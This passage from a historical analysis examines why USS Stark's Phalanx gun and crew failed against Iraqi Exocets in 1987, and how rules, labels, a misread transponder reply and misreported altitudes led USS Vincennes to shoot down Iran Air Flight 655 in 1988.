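A Phalanx mount has its own search and tracking radars, and its computer detects a target, assesses whether it is a threat, fires and checks the result without data from the rest of the ship. In automatic mode, it would therefore have worked despite most of the failures in the CIC. It did not need the missile alarm that the SLQ-32 operator had silenced, the lookout's message that went no further than a sailor on the telephone circuit, or a judgment of Iraqi intentions.

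MaritimeQuest's *Oliver Hazard Perry Class Guided Missile Frigates Armament* lists an effective range of 1,625 yards for the gun. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* gives its rate of fire as 3,000 rounds a minute. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour crosses that distance in about five and a half seconds, long enough for the gun to fire about 275 rounds.

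The manual setting would have helped less, because the computer then only recommends firing and an operator has to act. Unnamed "authoritative sources" told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual the radar should have sounded an alarm in time for the crew to shoot. That assumes somebody was at the control panel, but the Phalanx operator had been away since about 2050. Another sailor in the CIC could have stepped in, but he would have had to understand the signal and act at once. Each nautical mile of warning beyond the gun's range would have given him only about seven seconds.

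How well the gun would have performed is harder to judge. Admiral Metcalf, who had recently retired as the Navy's deputy chief for surface warfare, wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Frigates Quo Vadis* that the Stark could defeat the Exocet "with an acceptable risk". He was defending the kind of deployment his own office had supported, and even he conceded some risk. On 14 May, three days before the attack, the Navy ran trials off Puerto Rico in which an Aegis cruiser and a frigate of the Stark's class faced simulated Exocets. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy rated its defences only "adequate" against the latest version of the missile, and the ships lost track of the incoming missile at times. The trials are better evidence about the ships' sensors than about the gun. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close to Destroyer* describes how, decades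 later, the destroyer Gravely's Phalanx reportedly shot down a missile close to the ship. The gun can therefore work, but one success doesn't show how often it does.

To save the Stark from serious damage, the gun would have had to stop both missiles. Sharp's team found that each missile carried roughly 300 pounds of unburnt propellant into the crew's sleeping quarters. They judged the first missile more damaging, although its warhead failed to explode, because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute blames the second for the deaths. Either way, a single Exocet could start a ruinous fire. Fires from one had sunk the British destroyer Sheffield five years earlier, according to Naval Gazing's *The Tanker War Part 2* (2025), a history blog's account of the attack on the Stark. If, for illustration, the gun had a 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile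 and the two attempts were independent, it would have stopped both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But the attempts would not really have been independent, because both missiles came from the same direction, and anything that blocked the gun's view of one would have blocked its view of the other.

### Thirty degrees off the bow

The Stark's only Phalanx was mounted aft near the helicopter hangars, with the superstructure between it and the bow. The ship was heading 300 degrees and the missiles came from about 270, roughly 30 degrees to the left of the bow.

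The sources disagree on how bad this angle was. The U.S. Naval Institute puts it near the limit of the gun's arc and thinks the missiles may have flown in along the edge of its blind zone. Cox says the ship's structure blocked the gun. The Los Angeles Times, reporting the officers' reprimands, also wrote that the ship had not manoeuvred to where the Phalanx could fire. None of them gives the arc's exact limit. The missiles' bearing is also uncertain. The Department of the Navy's released findings put it at about 270, but the crew's first radio call gave the ship's bearing from the pilot as 078. That would put the aircraft at 258 from the ship, or 42 degrees off the bow. With the gun's limit somewhere in this region, a difference of 12 degrees could determine whether it had a clear shot.

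A turn to the right would have removed the doubt. Sixty degrees would have put the missiles square on the ship's left side, and thirty would have moved them well away from the bow. A left turn would have been a mistake because it would first have swung the bow and its blind zone across the missiles' path. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*, an official ship history, gives the frigate's speed at the time as ten knots. If it turned at one degree a second, a rough guess for that speed, the full sixty degrees would have taken a minute. The crew had about four minutes after the Mirage turned towards them.

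No setting on the Phalanx could have given the ship that minute of steering. Someone had to see that the aircraft might attack and tell the bridge.

### The unreported fault

The miswired part of the Phalanx was its elevation resolver, which measures how far up or down the gun is pointing. An error there can make the gun shoot high or low. The Navy has not released an estimate of how much the fault would have mattered, and the U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action. The gun would probably have fired, but it is much less certain that it would have hit a missile skimming the sea.

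Crews usually gained confidence in the gun's aim by firing a short test burst, called a pre-action calibration, and the Stark's was overdue. The Naval History and Heritage Command records that an earlier crew first did this in December 1982, in Condition III off the coasts of El Salvador and Nicaragua. They fired 93 rounds, which takes less than two seconds at 3,000 rounds a minute. The crew of 1987 could have done the same on patrol.

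People ashore had little reason to worry about the Stark's Phalanx gun. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the ship's routine readiness report on the day of the attack had not mentioned a problem with it. The newspaper also reported that, as late as June, the Pentagon's account of the joint inquiry with Iraq described the Stark as patrolling with "all weapons systems operational". A fleet commander who had relied on automatic guns to make up for inattentive crews would still have needed those crews to report whether the guns worked.

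### Brindel's reason

Brindel's fear for harmless low-flying aircraft does not explain how the crew had set the gun. He told the Los Angeles Times and other reporters that the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, but Sharp's team found that it never left stand-by. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the gun was off until the crew put it in stand-by at about 2108. Both accounts contradict that of Brindel, who was in his cabin.

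His reason, the danger of shooting at a friendly aircraft, is an argument for manual over automatic but not for stand-by, because a gun in manual doesn't fire until a person tells it to. The crew could have had the Phalanx searching all evening without putting anyone at risk.

The argument against automatic mode drew both support and criticism. Colonel Harry Summers wrote in the opinion piece *Stark Tragedy* (Summers, 1987) that, under the orders in force, Brindel was right to use manual mode and "would have been derelict" to use automatic. Industry sources quoted by the Associated Press countered that the crew could program the gun, in either mode, to look only for targets moving at missile speeds.

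The industry sources were right about most traffic. The Mirage approached at 290 to 335 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, while an Exocet flies at more than 500 and helicopters are far slower than either. But a fighter on a fast, low run can fly at missile speeds, and Phalanx's designers meant it to shoot at such aircraft. A speed limit would have reduced the danger Brindel described without removing it. With Iraqi aircraft passing overhead daily during weeks of patrol, a captain could reasonably have refused to accept even a small chance of killing a friendly pilot.

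The argument is much weaker when applied to one aircraft for ten minutes. MaritimeQuest gives the gun a maximum range of 6,000 yards, about three nautical miles. The crew expected the Mirage to pass at 4 miles or at 11, out of the gun's reach either way. Moncrief could have switched the gun to automatic when the Mirage turned, as the U.S. Naval Institute thinks he should have, and back once it had gone. The gun would have endangered the pilot only if he had come closer than anyone predicted, at high speed.

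### Two and a half minutes

The first missile was in flight for about two and a half minutes, or a little over two if it flew just under the speed of sound, so the crew had no longer than that to respond after the launch. Summers had allowed them "some 60 seconds".

| Defence | Latest time to decide | What set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Radio warning, or illumination with fire-control radar | Before launch | Only the pilot could respond; a missile in flight could not |
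| Starting a Phalanx that was switched off | 5 to 6 minutes before impact | Warm-up time |
| Turning the ship broadside | About 1 minute before impact | Rate of turn |
| Chaff from unarmed launchers | About 1 minute before impact | A sailor had to go on deck |
| Chaff from armed launchers | Seconds before impact | Someone had to know a missile was coming |
| Phalanx already warm, in stand-by or manual | Seconds before impact | Someone had to know a missile was coming |
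| Phalanx in automatic | No decision needed after launch | Arc of fire and condition of the gun |

The table omits the Standard missile because it could not have prevented the first Exocet launch. MaritimeQuest gives its range as 17 nautical miles, and the pilot fired from 22.5. It might have prevented the second launch. Closing at about 360 knots, the Mirage came within 17 miles about 55 seconds after its first launch and fired again 15 seconds later. A Standard missile needs perhaps 25 seconds to cover that distance at top speed, so the crew would have had about 45 seconds from the first launch to recognise it, lock on to the Mirage and fire. During that time, the crew was still recording the lookout's report of a bright light as a surface contact. The frigate's 76 mm gun had a range of under 11 nautical miles and could not have reached the Mirage before either launch.

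If the Naval Institute is right that the crew had switched the Phalanx off, it would have needed the five to six minutes of warm-up given in Thompson's report. To have it ready by the impact, the crew would have had to switch it on while the Mirage was still 37 to 42 miles away and appeared to be passing by. According to Naval Gazing, the gun needs the warm-up to start its computers, run self-tests and warm its hydraulics. If Sharp's team is right that the gun was in stand-by, much of that was already done, and the crew could have brought it into use far later.

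Chaff might have been the better option for a crew that recognised the threat late. The U.S. Naval Institute believes that fully armed launchers could have put up a complete cloud within seconds, and that it could have worked even at the last moment. Chaff didn't need a clear arc or a working resolver, but someone had to order its launch, and nobody with the authority to do so knew that a missile was in the air.

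### The Coontz at 39 miles

On 14 May, the crew of the destroyer Coontz took precautions against a Mirage when it was 39 miles away. The Stark's crew would have had to switch on a cold Phalanx at about the same distance. The Coontz's precautions, from the radio challenge to the arming of the chaff, involved no automatic weapon and did not put the Mirage's pilot at risk, and the crew could have reversed them all within minutes.

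The crew's actions also match the table closely. The radio call was the only step that could have prevented an attack, and the crew made it while the pilot could still respond. They did the slow jobs, turning the ship and arming the chaff, before they knew whether these would be needed.

The Coontz's encounter shows what precautions another American crew thought a passing Iraqi aircraft warranted, but it does not prove that the ship's defences would have worked, because the Mirage never turned towards it. Naval Gazing contrasts Brindel with several other captains in the region, citing the Coontz as an example, and argues that he had not given his crew a sense of urgency about protecting their ship. Inexperience is a poor explanation for the difference, since the Stark and the Coontz had left for the Gulf in the same group in February, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

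If the Stark's crew had done the same at 39 miles, between 2103 and 2104, the Iraqi pilot would have had a radio call more than three minutes before his first launch. His superiors said he was monitoring the radio, so he might well have turned away. If he had attacked anyway, the ship would have been broadside to the missiles, with chaff ready and a clear field of fire for the Phalanx.

### Automatic by order

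A crew that took the Mirage seriously would have been the most likely to set the Phalanx to automatic, but it would probably also have called the pilot and turned the ship. To separate the machine's effect from the crew's, suppose instead that the fleet had ordered every ship on picket duty to keep its Phalanx on automatic and nothing else about the Stark had changed.

The order to put the Phalanx in automatic mode would have made up for the crew's failures of attention, as well as the lookout's lost report and the silenced alarm. Even with Moncrief missing the turn, the Phalanx operator in the toilet and the captain in his cabin, the gun would still have searched for the missiles. These failures left the crew unaware of the missiles until seconds before impact, and a weapon that fires by itself is designed for that situation.

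An order to use automatic defences would not have made up for the late radio call, because a Phalanx cannot warn anybody off. The missed calibration would have remained, as would the wiring fault, which the crew had neither found nor reported. The order might have made the crew check the gun more carefully, but it might equally have made them trust it more. The ship would still have been on course 300, with its only Phalanx behind the superstructure and two missiles coming in close to the edge of the gun's arc.

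## What did the Navy change after the Stark?

The Navy changed what it told its captains about firing first and what it told foreign pilots about flying near American ships. It barely changed the captains' authority to fire first, because the orders in force in May 1987 already let them shoot before an attacker did. Changes to equipment and training are harder to trace because censors removed nearly all of the Sharp team's recommendations from the version of its report that the Department of the Navy released. The only subjects still legible in Admiral Trost's instructions for carrying out the recommendations are search and rescue, medical response, casualties and awards.

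More changes reached the Gulf before 3 July 1988, and the Navy tied only some of them to the Stark.

| Date | What happened | Did the Navy tie it to the Stark? |
|---|---|---|
| By September 1986 | Gulf order tells captains not to absorb a first attack | No, it came earlier |
| After May 1987 | Captains told to act on hostile intent | Yes |
| 8 September 1987 | New notice to airmen | Yes |
| 29 April 1988 | Protection extended to neutral shipping | No |
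| 14 May 1988 | Order to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" | No |
| 23 May 1988 | Message setting out the rules that applied on 3 July | No |
| 28 June 1988 | First airline timetable sent to the ships | No |

### The right to fire first

The sentence about not absorbing a first attack comes from a Middle East Force operation order that applied to the Stark. U.S. Department of Defense investigators quoted the order again in their report on the Vincennes. According to a 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article, a broader right to strike first against an immediate threat already existed in Navy Regulations of 1973 and in the worldwide peacetime rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved in 1981.

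The Gulf order also ranked the threats, on a page dated September 1986. Terrorist or suicide attack came first, with a warning that it would most likely come from a craft that seemed to behave normally, such as a cargo plane or a civilian aircraft. Open attack by Iranian or Iraqi warplanes ranked lower, though it was also called serious. An officer on the Stark who had read this had some reason to worry less about a Mirage, while one on the Vincennes who had read it had little reason to feel safe because an aircraft flew like an airliner. Fogarty's team listed a possible suicide attack among the grounds for the decision to fire on Flight 655, a concern already in the Gulf order before the Stark was hit.

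### What captains heard after May 1987

Admiral Crowe wrote that, as a result of the Stark, Gulf commanders received revised rules that "clarified" their authority to act against hostile intent, meaning signs of an imminent attack. They did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews. However, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the rules stayed officially the same and Crowe visited the Gulf to urge commanders to read "hostile intent" more broadly. If an aircraft's radar locked on to a ship and the captain thought he was under threat, he should do what was necessary, including shooting first.

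The two versions differ over the paperwork but agree on the effect. The Naval Institute article helps explain why a revision could do little more than clarify the rules. No rule can cover every situation in which a captain may need to fire, and the only definite line is crossed when an opponent fires first. Until then, the decision depends on the judgment of the person on the scene, much as it does when a police officer decides whether to use a gun. Senior officers could change which mistake captains worried about most, and after May 1987 they stressed the danger of waiting too long.

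Crowe's example of a radar lock-on closely fits the Stark, because the Mirage's radar had locked on to the ship before the pilot fired. But none of the American ships detected any radar from Flight 655, so a captain who strictly required a lock-on would have had a reason to hold fire, and Captain Rogers did at first hold fire for that reason.

Washington announced new rules again in spring 1988, when it extended American protection to neutral ships. On 2 May, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported the first convoy since that announcement. By July, captains were working under rules that their superiors had revised for more than one reason, and a year of fighting with Iran had passed since the attack on the Stark.

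### A notice to pilots

On 8 September 1987, the Joint Chiefs issued an updated notice to airmen, a standard warning to pilots, covering the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf of Oman and the northern Arabian Sea. It announced that American warships were taking extra precautions and that pilots in the region had to listen on one of the two emergency frequencies. Crowe added that pilots who failed to identify themselves, or who flew in a threatening way, could put their aircraft at risk. The State Department and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, reported that the notice went to Iran's government through official channels.

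The notice relied on pilots to help the ships identify their aircraft. Few airlines changed their routes, and Crowe and the Naval Institute article both criticized them for it. But 18 commercial routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable water, so an airline would have needed a long detour to avoid the Navy. The notice also depended on pilots listening for warnings when they were busy. Fogarty's team thought the pilot of Flight 655 was probably not monitoring the international emergency frequency, because he was climbing after take-off and had to talk to two sets of controllers. The U.S. Naval Institute also doubts that he heard the warnings. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known that a warning was meant for him, since the investigators found that the ships' standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were addressing.

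The Navy was slower to give its ships information about airliners. Ships arriving in the Gulf received a general briefing on commercial traffic that did not include specific routes or schedules. The Gulf command first sent them airline timetables on 28 June 1988, more than 13 months after the attack on the Stark and five days before the Vincennes fired. The timetables included Flight 655, which was due to leave Bandar Abbas at 9.50 on Tuesdays and Sundays.

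### A fighter in April and an airliner in June

In the battle of 18 April 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Wainwright fired missiles at an approaching Iranian F-4, one of eleven that took off from Bandar Abbas that day, and damaged it after its pilot did not answer repeated warnings. The crew had identified the threat correctly and acted as Crowe had asked. Trainor (1988) called the day's fighting the most significant American surface action since the battle of Leyte Gulf in 1944, under a headline that gave some credit to the new rules, *Revised rules help commanders in Gulf crisis*.

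Captains also learned from the success in April what an Iranian attack would look like. The F-4 had flown from Bandar Abbas towards a cruiser while American ships were fighting on the surface, and its pilot had ignored the radio. On 3 July, Flight 655 matched that description in the waters where most of the April fighting had taken place. Rogers later listed the Iranian fighters' flights of 18 April among his reasons for treating the airliner as hostile.

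On 8 June the crew of the frigate USS Halyburton challenged British Airways Flight 147 almost continuously as it was landing at Dubai. Following the notice to airmen, the pilot acknowledged the call and turned as the ship directed, which immediately led to a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested formally, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

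The Halyburton incident showed that a warship's crew could tell an airliner to turn without knowing what else was in the sky around it, while the controllers who did know were on other frequencies. Each American ship had only one radio of the kind airliners use. Crews kept it on the emergency frequency, and changing its preset channels could take an hour or more. The incident also gave pilots approaching a busy airport a good reason not to obey a warship at once. Flight 147 was presumably one of the two airliners that American ships challenged in the month before the shootdown. If so, one of those two challenges nearly caused a collision, though two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

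### "Unknown assumed enemy"

A local instruction required operators to label every aircraft track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Fogarty's team traced the rule to an air-defence message that a task-group commander in the Gulf sent on 14 May 1988. They cited no earlier version, although one may have existed.

The Stark attack is an unlikely cause of the message, which went out almost a year after May 1987 and 26 days after the battle with Iran. The message also covered only aircraft from Iran, although an Iraqi pilot had hit the Stark. A commander who wanted to prevent another such attack would have had as much reason to distrust tracks from the north-west, where Iraq lies.

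The instruction covered airliners too, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas on 3 July alone. Following this written order, an operator on the Vincennes manually labelled Flight 655 "assumed enemy" as it left the coast. The same operator gave that label to an Iranian C-130 transport that took off at about the time the Vincennes launched its missiles. Aegis could also apply the label automatically, but the crew had set that function for aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was far below both limits.

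The label alone did not permit anyone to fire. The rules of 23 May required positive identification before a captain declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, unless the aircraft attacked or showed hostile intent. But because of the label, the crew now had to find evidence that an aircraft from Iran was harmless, and there was very little to find for an airliner whose pilot was not answering.

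Crowe thought the label "unidentified, assumed hostile" mattered a great deal. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he said the aircraft would have kept that label even if no crewman had reported a military identification signal. In his endorsement of the inquiry, he added that the captain would have been obliged to treat it just as he would an F-14. Crowe was defending Rogers, but if he was right, a crew that had made no false F-14 report could still have shot down an airliner because of the default their superiors had given them. Fogarty's team gave more weight to the crew's errors and thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computer.

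General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, reviewed Fogarty's findings a month after the shootdown. He promised to correct the instruction that "all" tracks from Iran should receive the label. He also ordered a change to the criteria for recognising a commercial flight, but censors have removed the details.

### Reprimands and medals

A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Kelso instead held an admiral's mast, a milder procedure, and gave each a letter of reprimand. His reasons included their bravery in saving the ship and the grief that long trials would cause the dead sailors' families. According to the Los Angeles Times, Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which would cost him about $100,000 in pension over his expected lifetime, and Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service with no pension.

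No one on the Vincennes received a comparable penalty. Fogarty's team found no negligent or culpable conduct, and Crowe wrote that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him". Crist had censured one officer, whose name is redacted, but the Secretary of Defense directed him to withdraw the censure, according to a memo in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Some of the crew later received medals, according to Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018).

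Together, the two cases suggest that the Navy punished captains for holding fire and forgave them for firing. An August 1988 column in Stars and Stripes counted the Stark among cases in which navies had held captains accountable, and said that Brindel had lost his career for "failing to defend his ship". But Brindel and Moncrief had accepted responsibility for a lack of readiness. A captain who knew the details would have concluded that he should man his consoles and call unknown aircraft early, while one who knew only the outcome might have concluded that he should shoot sooner.

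When Rogers made his decision on 3 July, he could have had in mind what happened to Brindel and Moncrief, but not the later treatment of the Vincennes' crew. Later officers had both cases to consider. *Rules of Engagement* (Phillips 1993), a thesis by a Canadian naval officer, described commanders as looking for a middle ground between what the two ships did. Phillips thought it as unsatisfactory to take casualties without firing in self-defence as to fire too soon or at an innocent target.

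### Did the Stark make the Vincennes more likely to fire?

The best evidence that the Stark attack influenced Rogers comes from Fogarty's team, which listed "The Stark incident" fourteenth among 16 matters on which he had primarily based his decision. The team also called the thought of the Stark "not the least" of the human factors at work. Crowe's account also supports this, since he wrote that every arriving ship heard about past incidents and about its responsibility to defend itself in good time.

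The investigators' findings also include the reasons Rogers recalled, and the Stark is not among them. Nor is it among the additional reasons given by his air-defence adviser, Golf Whiskey, or those of Rear Admiral Less, who approved the engagement. This weakens the claim that the Stark influenced the decision to fire, but does not refute it. All three men were listing what they knew about one aircraft, whereas the memory of the Stark would have affected how much evidence they wanted before firing. A captain may not notice such an influence, though an investigator can also easily assume it was there.

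There are strong explanations for the Vincennes shootdown besides the influence of the Stark attack. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian boats, its crew had wrongly reported the airliner as a descending F-14, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence staff had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Each of these would have worried a crew even if the Stark had never been attacked. Drawing on his experience as a naval officer, Hayes (1989) concluded in *Naval Rules of Engagement* that the rules only provide a framework and that other factors weigh heavily in a decision to use force.

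The conduct of other ships suggests that the Stark attack had not left captains generally too quick to fire. Fogarty's findings mention no missile fired at any of the 125 Iranian military aircraft that American crews challenged in the month before the shootdown. On 2 July the crew of the cruiser USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 that they considered potentially threatening. The next day the captain of the Sides, under the same orders as Rogers, judged Flight 655 no threat. His decision was easier because his ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it, but the orders clearly allowed that judgment.

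The attack on the Stark probably led captains in the Gulf to want less evidence before firing, since Crowe set out to make them readier to act. The battle of 18 April, the F-14s at Bandar Abbas and the instruction of 14 May better explain why the Vincennes crew believed they were facing a fighter, because they were more recent and concerned Iran, whereas an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the Stark. Fogarty's team did not blame the rules of engagement and recommended leaving them unchanged.

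## Why did the Vincennes take a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter?

The Vincennes' crew identified Flight 655 as an F-14 about three minutes after it took off, because of a military transponder reply that came from another aircraft. They kept that identification even though the airliner was climbing steadily and sending a civil code. In the last half-minute before Captain Rogers decided to fire, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship. The ship's tapes show that it never descended.

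### Seven minutes

The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and come from Fogarty's investigation for the U.S. Department of Defense. His team took some times from the tapes, to the second, and estimated others from testimony and logs.

The radar detected the airliner at 0647, over the runway at Bandar Abbas. By then the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian boats for four minutes. An operator gave the track the standing label "unknown assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable at his console but found no match because Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. An F-14 had patrolled from the same airfield on each of the previous eight days. Several people in the CIC also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence room had just announced an F-14. The man on duty there denied it, but Fogarty's team thought the alert had probably come from that room.

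At 0650 the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence material linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the headset circuit. In the same minute Golf Whiskey, the senior air-defence officer, told the flagship that an Iranian F-14 was inbound, and another crew member typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but he too reported it to other units as an F-14.

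One of the cruiser's two deck guns had just jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the TAO ordered a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the CIC.

At 0651, with the aircraft 28 miles away, Golf Whiskey told Rear Admiral Less that the ship would fire on it at 20 miles unless it turned away. Lieutenant William Montford, who was keeping the log behind the senior officers, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

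The aircraft reached 20 miles at 0652 and Golf Whiskey asked to fire. Rogers held off because nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and instead ordered the crew to warn the aircraft by illuminating it with fire-control radar. The tapes suggest that this warning never went out. The missile system supervisor pressed the button to request illumination more than 20 times, but the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation, and the system assigned no radar to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key. Nevertheless, the aircraft appeared to turn after the illumination order, and Golf Whiskey counted this as evidence of hostility.

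Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the airliner at 06:54:43.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | Take-off |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | A military code |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | 8,000 feet and descending |
| 0652 | 20 | About 10,000 | Descending between 25 and 20 miles |
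| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | 7,800 feet at 450 knots |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 | 7,800 feet and descending at 445 knots |
| 06:54:22 (launch) | 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 feet and declining |
| 06:54:43 (impact) | 8 | 13,500 | 7,000 feet at 6 miles |

The recorded speed in the last minute was 380 to 385 knots. The recollections in the table come from several people, and not everyone in the CIC shared them. Montford testified that he never saw any sign of a descent.

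### A reply from the airfield

The identification supervisor obtained the military code through the remote control indicator, a console whose range is set by hand. The tapes show that he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. He did not adjust the range, so the console kept accepting replies from the distance of the airfield.

A transponder on the ground 47 miles away would normally be below the ship's horizon. That morning a layer of air over the sea, reaching up to about 485 feet, trapped radio signals and carried them much further than usual. Fogarty's team concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, perhaps a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14, could have answered the query, but they could not say which aircraft it was.

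The Mode II reply did not come from Flight 655. The automatic Aegis queries, which tie each reply to a track, recorded only Mode III code 6760 from the airliner. Airbus told the investigators that it had never delivered an airliner with a Mode II transponder. The supervisor also misremembered the civil code as 6675.

The team suggested another source of confusion, an Iranian C-130 that was transmitting Mode I, code 11, which is easy to mistake for Mode II, code 1100. But the C-130 took off only as the Vincennes was launching its missiles, so it is a better explanation for what operators remembered afterwards than for the announcement at 0650.

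### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending. He testified that he spoke in every gap on the circuit so that the senior officers would not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, and others said he was yelling by the end.

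The coordinator's own display would have shown the altitude rising. One explanation from Fogarty's team is that he may have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or misread his display and swapped the two. General Crist, who reviewed the findings, noted that the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile. A listener who heard the ranges "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have inferred exactly that rate. However, the coordinator testified that he had reported a declining altitude, so the mistake cannot have been entirely his listeners'.

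Several other people remembered a descent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of them, a radar operator, said he had heard that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet, and that his console did not show altitude. Several witnesses gave a figure of 7,800 feet, which was roughly the airliner's real altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. The ship's report later that day also gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots. Investigators did not begin interviewing the crew until three days after the shootdown, so the witnesses had plenty of time to absorb one another's figures.

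### What reached the captain

Golf Whiskey could have caught the mistake. He had served aboard for five years, was fully qualified in air defence, and had a display in front of him that showed the aircraft's altitude. Crist found that he accepted the reports without checking the display and told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending. Golf Whiskey testified that he "had no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports.

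The watch organisation made such a mistake more likely. Golf Whiskey was advising Rogers on the air threat while also speaking to the flagship by radio about both battles. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who might have checked the reports for him, was an inexperienced officer who had qualified for the job aboard ship. In the final minute he pressed "engage" repeatedly without selecting a weapon. According to Fogarty's team, the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted man, thought this officer weak and took the lead himself, which gave him more influence than the watch plan intended.

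The large screens in the command area showed everyone the crew's identification of the aircraft as an F-14, but not its altitude. Each officer had to call up the altitude, which was evidence against that identification, on his own console. He also had to remember the previous figure to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

The screen also misleadingly showed the airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the airway, but Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre line and thought the flight's position unusual.

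Rogers, who was commanding by negation, kept his own screen and selector on the boats, which he considered the more urgent threat. The reports he received about the aircraft were conclusions that it was an F-14, was ignoring warnings, had turned into an attack position, and was descending and speeding up. The only contrary opinion he heard was Montford's, which was correct, but nobody followed it up. A captain who has delegated the air picture needs his air-defence officer to test such an opinion, and Golf Whiskey had already made up his mind.

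### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked for medical advice because the testimony and the tapes disagreed badly. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their analysis, his team concluded that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The team called the mechanism scenario fulfilment, which means unconsciously bending evidence to fit an expected scenario. They applied it chiefly to the tactical information coordinator, who had become convinced after the Mode II report that he was watching an F-14.

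Rogers rejected this explanation. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a passage from Rogers's memoir giving a medical team's opinion that it was "highly implausible" for five or more experienced people to share one distortion. The team had spent three days with the crew and found them psychologically fit for combat. But its visit ended on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed his report, so he could not have considered its opinion. In October, five psychologists representing the American Psychological Association told a House panel that predictable failures of judgment under stress had contributed to the shootdown. They had read the official report but had not visited the ship.

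The evidence does not require five people to have each misread a separate display, which weakens the medical team's objection. One man reporting a descent on a circuit that most of the team shared could have given the others the idea, and at least one witness who remembered a drop had no altitude display to misread. Scenario fulfilment also explains why the crew's errors about the code, speed and altitude all made the airliner look more like a fighter. But the investigators inferred scenario fulfilment from the mismatch between testimony and tapes, and it cannot explain why people remembered particular figures.

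### Track 4474

The rival explanation is that operators read the correct figures for the wrong aircraft. The airliner's first track number was 4474. At 0648 the Vincennes' system replaced it with 4131, which the Sides was already using for the same aircraft. At 0651 the British warship HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 over Link 11 for a friendly strike plane more than 100 miles to the south-east.

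Dotterway (1992) proposed this explanation in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. According to Roberts, the thesis adviser, Dotterway argued that the second aircraft was a descending A-6 attack plane from the carrier Forrestal and that Aegis, not an operator, had transposed the numbers. A track coordinator would normally have noticed, but the crew had only about three minutes. Dotterway used data from Rogers and his crew. *The Vincennes Incident* (1995), by Roberts and Dotterway, calls the transposition "one possible explanation". Cox presents it as fact. In his account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474, and the CIC answered, correctly for that number, that it was descending at 450 knots.

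The best evidence for this explanation is the speed the crew remembered, 445 to 450 knots. When an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected the second track numbered 4474, the tapes recorded it at 448 knots, more than 60 knots faster than the airliner. Track number 4474 was also in use when some operators thought they first saw a descent, between 25 and 20 miles.

The rest of the record fits this explanation less well. Fogarty's timeline lists only one operator selecting the second 4474, for five seconds, and he would have seen a friendly aircraft 110 miles away. The tactical information coordinator's ranges were those of the airliner. The second 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after that operator selected it, before the false altitudes began to reach Rogers at about 06:53:45.

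Fogarty's team found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once and concluded that no track crossover had occurred. This is evidence against a swap inside the computers, but it does not rule out the simpler mistake Cox describes, someone asking about an aircraft by its old number. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, and the tapes did not capture what Rogers and Golf Whiskey selected on their consoles, so nobody can check Cox's version of the exchange.

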